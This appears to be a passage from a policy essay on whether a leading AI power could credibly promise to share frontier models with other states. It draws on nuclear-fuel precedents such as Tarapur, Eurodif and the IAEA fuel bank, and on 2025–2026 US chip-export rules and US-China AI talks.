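A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Earlier controls covered chips and chipmaking tools.

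*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned only for selected American organisations. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

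The interruption probably did limited harm, because it was short and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A country that had given up its own programme in return for the best American model would have been worse off. It would have had no comparable model of its own while it waited for a decision in Washington in which it had no part.

### How a leader could tie its hands

Justen suggests several ways for the United States to make its promises more credible.

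The simplest way for the United States to make a promise to share AI more credible would be to make modest sharing promises now and keep them, so that other governments have some evidence that it keeps its word when the stakes are higher. An international body could also check that both sides comply, or the parties could check each other.

Agreements could proceed in small steps that either side can reverse. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke its word. The parties could also agree on penalties in advance, or write the promise into a treaty. A treaty is harder to abandon than a promise made in a speech, but it doesn't bind a later government completely. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice.

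Justen suggests escrow, in which a neutral party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it stops sharing. He calls the idea speculative, but hostile governments have used escrow. In January 1981, Iran and the United States were arranging the release of American hostages, and each feared that the other wouldn't follow through if it acted first. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. The money became available once Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran.

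That exchange ended quickly, but a deal on AI might have to last for decades. A deposit of $500 billion is about 1.7 percent of a $30 trillion economy. If AI made that economy four times as large, the same deposit would be about 0.4 percent, so the leader would have to keep adding to it.

The neutral party could instead hold a copy of the leader's model weights and give it to the recipient if the leader ended access. Software buyers sometimes make a similar arrangement in case the seller goes out of business. The recipient would keep the model it depended on but get no newer ones. The leader would have to trust the neutral party to protect the weights from theft, which is hard if one leak could spread the model everywhere.

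All these tools work only if breaking a promise would hurt the leader. Justen warns that this may stop being true if advanced AI gives the leader new weapons, enormous wealth or protection from nuclear attack. The leader could then break almost any agreement with little harm to itself. Other states might refuse a deal as soon as they believed this could happen, even if they were wrong.

This is why he thinks China might demand power sharing as well as benefits. In a tense enough situation, China might even prefer to attack American data centres before the United States gained such an advantage.

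But some forms of power sharing don't solve the problem. A veto over how the United States uses its models works only as long as the United States respects it. Model weights, chips and trained engineers already in China would still be there if the United States broke the agreement, but they would also be the most dangerous things for it to hand over.

### Fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium that the two reactors at Tarapur would need for thirty years. This long-term promise was as firm as a contract could make it, but India also promised to use no other fuel there, which left it with no second supplier.

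That promise conflicted with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, the 1978 law that made American nuclear exports conditional on inspections at all of a buyer's plants. The law allowed a grace period of about two years, but India accepted inspectors at Tarapur and refused to allow them at all its other plants.

The law did not stop the fuel shipments at once. Each one needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When the commission's members split evenly over one application in 1978, President Carter let the shipment go ahead. In 1980 the commission refused two applications and Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block him, but the Senate supported him by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 President Reagan and India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, settled the matter by agreeing that France would supply the fuel instead.

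India argued that Congress had changed a contract after both sides signed it. If the United States stopped supplying fuel, Indian officials said, India would no longer have to accept inspections at Tarapur or ask for American consent before reprocessing the used fuel. American opponents of the shipments answered that India had exploded a nuclear device first. They had good reason to want stricter terms, but the plutonium for that device came from the CIRUS reactor, so the United States was changing the terms for Tarapur because of what India had done under a different deal.

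The French fuel kept the reactors running, so India's best protection was a second supplier. Indian engineers also developed a fuel that replaced some of the enriched uranium with plutonium. The unreliable supply thus gave India another reason to work on reprocessing, the part of the technology that suppliers most wanted it to avoid.

With that dispute in mind, India negotiated a new agreement with the United States in 2007 on much better terms than the promise of 1963. The United States agreed to support India in building up a reserve of fuel to last the lifetime of its reactors. If the supply still failed, the United States would bring together other suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore it. The agreement also refers to "corrective measures" that India might take if foreign supplies stopped.

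A leader can also let its customers down without meaning to punish them. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts for uranium enrichment because it had already sold all its plants' capacity. Brazil, which was buying an American reactor, turned to West Germany. The following year West Germany agreed to sell it reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. An AI company that runs short of computing power might similarly serve its best-paying customers before foreign governments that use its models at a discount.

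### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Part ownership might seem safer than a supply contract. In the mid-1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a company that several European countries had founded to enrich uranium at a plant in France. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant and expected to receive a tenth of the enriched uranium.

Iran never received any uranium from the plant. Iranian officials say their country paid for a share of the plant and France kept what it produced, and they have cited this ever since as proof that Iran can't rely on foreign fuel and must enrich its own uranium.

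After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government itself cut back the nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. It later asked for its money back, and then for enriched uranium as well. France argued that Iran had given up its right to the fuel. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, when France finished repaying the loan with interest. Iran kept its shares but did not keep a right to enriched uranium.

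So Eurodif is weak evidence that a supplier will cheat a partner that keeps its side of the bargain, but stronger evidence that a minority share gives little security when the plant is in another country. The French government could decide what left the plant, and Iran could only argue about compensation. A country that owned 10 percent of a joint AI project in the United States would have a similar problem, unless it also held a copy of the weights or had computing power at home.

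### Fuel banks

International fuel banks are meant to protect countries from this kind of interruption. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank if governments contributed another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived at its store in Kazakhstan in 2019. It resembled the bank Eisenhower had proposed, but it was meant to reassure buyers rather than to reduce stocks of bombs.

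The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to run one large reactor for three years. A member state can buy from it if political events have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market. The state must pay the market price and have safeguards on all its nuclear material, with no unresolved violations. The IAEA's Director General decides whether it qualifies, so the country that cut off the fuel can't veto the sale. Russia keeps a separate reserve of 120 tonnes for the IAEA's members, and the United States created another by diluting uranium from its weapons programme.

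The IAEA bank doesn't require buyers to give up enrichment. Several developing countries had feared that it would, and its supporters had to assure them that they would keep their rights. This made the bank easier to accept but less useful for limiting the spread of enrichment plants. Iran went on enriching, and no country is known to have needed the bank's fuel.

Access to AI would be harder to insure this way. Low-enriched uranium is a standard product that different suppliers can provide, whereas a model in a bank would start to go out of date as soon as the leader released a better one. A reserve of computing power in several countries might work better, because recipients could use it to run whatever models they could still get. But somebody would have to replace the chips every few years, and recipients could also use them to train models.

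### Keeping a way back

North Korea had the kind of insurance that Justen wants for China. Under an agreement of October 1994, it froze its plutonium programme but did not dismantle it. The United States promised to arrange two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

Neither side fully kept the agreement. The reactors were years late, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and in December the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors the same month. It then restarted its old reactor and reprocessed about 8,000 used fuel rods it had kept in storage since 1994. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

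The freeze let North Korea restart its nuclear program quickly if the benefits stopped. But it also left North Korea a quick way to a bomb, whoever was to blame for the breakdown. Any reversible promise carries this risk, because it protects even a dishonest recipient.

Iran also kept some of its options under the 2015 nuclear agreement. It put roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage instead of destroying them, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's limits, and a year later Iran began to exceed them. Any government considering trading away its AI programme will know about this case, in which the leader left the deal because a new president disliked its terms.

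Unless the leader also agreed to slow down, a freeze would protect a laggard in AI less than it protected either country, because a halted AI programme loses value much faster than stored centrifuges do.

### What the United States shares now

In its main policies since 2025, the United States has not asked any other country to promise not to build frontier AI in return for access. It mostly offers chips or services in exchange for money, security rules and political alignment.

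| Policy | What the United States or its companies provide | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-export framework, January 2025 | Advanced chips, with few limits for close allies | Security rules, and a cap for most countries |
| American AI export programme, July 2025 | Packages of chips, models and applications, with possible government finance | American export rules |
| Chip sales to the Gulf | Some of Nvidia's best chips | Security, reporting and investment in the United States |
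| Chip sales to China | Older chips, such as Nvidia's H200 | Licences, limits on volume and a payment to the government |
| Limited release of Mythos 5 | Use of a model with unusual hacking ability | Selection by Anthropic and approval by the government |

The Biden administration announced the chip-export framework a week before it left office. The framework put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most others could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, not counting small orders and sales to approved companies. A country could double its cap by aligning its export controls and security policies with American ones.

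The framework would have made frontier AI difficult for these countries to develop, though it did not require them to forgo it. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 50,000 chips would need about 19 months to train one model with 10²⁷ operations. The framework was a form of denial with a generous allowance for ordinary use, rather than an offer that the other countries had accepted.

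Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class. The change was welcome to most buyers, but it also showed those who had planned data centres around the rule that the US could abandon its terms four months after setting them.

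President Trump took nearly the opposite approach in his July 2025 order on AI exports. He invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers the whole system, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and told federal agencies to support the best proposals with loans and guarantees. The stated purpose was to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Buyers would depend on American suppliers instead. The order does not cover what buyers may build for themselves.

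Washington also allowed chip sales to the United Arab Emirates without requiring the country to stop developing its own AI models, which include the Falcon series. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had already promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home.

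In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for selling H200 chips to China. Exporters may ship no more than half as many as they sell to American customers, and the American government takes a quarter of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry. This would be consistent with China not trusting the United States as a supplier, though Beijing also has industrial reasons to favour its own manufacturers.

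Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested selling China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This resembles Justen's idea of sharing older generations of models, but Trump did not ask China for restraint in return.

The terms changed again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company was based in the United States. It wanted to stop Chinese firms from renting the chips there. A Malaysian data-centre company could lose its supply because of what its neighbours' customers might do, even if it had followed every rule.

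Access to the strongest models also depends on a mix of private and government decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), about 200 organisations, including the American government, could use Mythos before the June order. Anthropic chose them to find and fix weaknesses in software with the model before attackers found them. This is a sensible way to share a dangerous model's benefits, but it doesn't give foreign governments a right to access that they could rely on.

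### What China offers

China's offers put more weight on equal access. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that stop others from doing so. In a September 2024 plan, China promised to provide developing countries with training, help with infrastructure and joint research. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

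China, Russia and 27 other countries founded the organisation in July 2026, according to a news item that nuclear-news reposted as *US proposes AI alert system with China* (2026). China presents it as an alternative to technological blocs, according to the same item. Members don't appear to promise to forgo frontier AI, and such a promise would contradict the principle of equal rights that China has been promoting.

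The most useful Chinese offer so far may come from companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of many of their models, and users who download them don't have to worry that Beijing will switch them off. But the companies could stop publishing new models, and a country without chips may have to run them on somebody else's servers.

Published weights solve much of the recipient's problem, but they can't support a bargain in which recipients agree not to compete. China can't take the model back from a country that starts its own frontier programme, so it has no way to enforce that condition.

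### Did Washington and Beijing discuss such a trade?

Trump and Xi Jinping announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, after its first session had taken place. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that this session was held during trade talks in the United States that month. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, dates the next session to 27 November.

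China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but the results the two governments have announced concern risks. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

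Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But even the incident channel's scope and operation were still unclear, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The public accounts mention no American offer to share AI's benefits and no Chinese offer to hold back in return. Diplomats may have discussed more in private, but the leaders' public statements make an early bargain look unlikely. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead.

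Beijing doesn't want to settle AI's future with Washington alone. Asked in September whether their dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should remain the main channel. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as calling the talks a path towards AI "for good and for all". With that phrase he appeals for wide access without saying what China would give up to get it.

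### What would recipients ask for?

Many of the states that would receive benefits say they want the means to build AI as well as permission to use it. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion African AI fund to pay for computing power, skills and local companies. They also wanted Africans to control African data. That July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for easier access to AI technology for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations.

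India has bought or rented tens of thousands of chips, which it offers to researchers and companies at subsidised prices. It also pays Indian companies to build models that work well in Indian languages. South Korea, a close American ally with good access to American AI, still wants a model it can run itself. In August 2025 it chose five teams to develop a national model, with the goal of reaching at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

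Governments usually call this "sovereign AI". They want it partly so that their own companies earn some of the money. They also want models that know their languages and laws. But a foreign supplier could meet those needs fairly well if governments trusted it to keep supplying them. The order of June 2026 gave them a practical reason not to, as the Tarapur dispute had done for buyers of nuclear fuel.

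The same governments might accept different terms in a negotiation from the ones they demand in public. Few of them could build a frontier model soon, so they would give up little by promising not to build one. Some might exchange that promise for cheap computing power and training, much as many countries with no prospect of a bomb joined the NPT. A country such as South Korea, with a large chip industry and skilled engineers, would be giving up more. It could reasonably ask for a stock of model weights and chips on its own soil, several independent suppliers, and the right to resume its own programme if deliveries stopped. India negotiated similar protections for its reactors in 2007, but it never agreed to give up its bombs in return.
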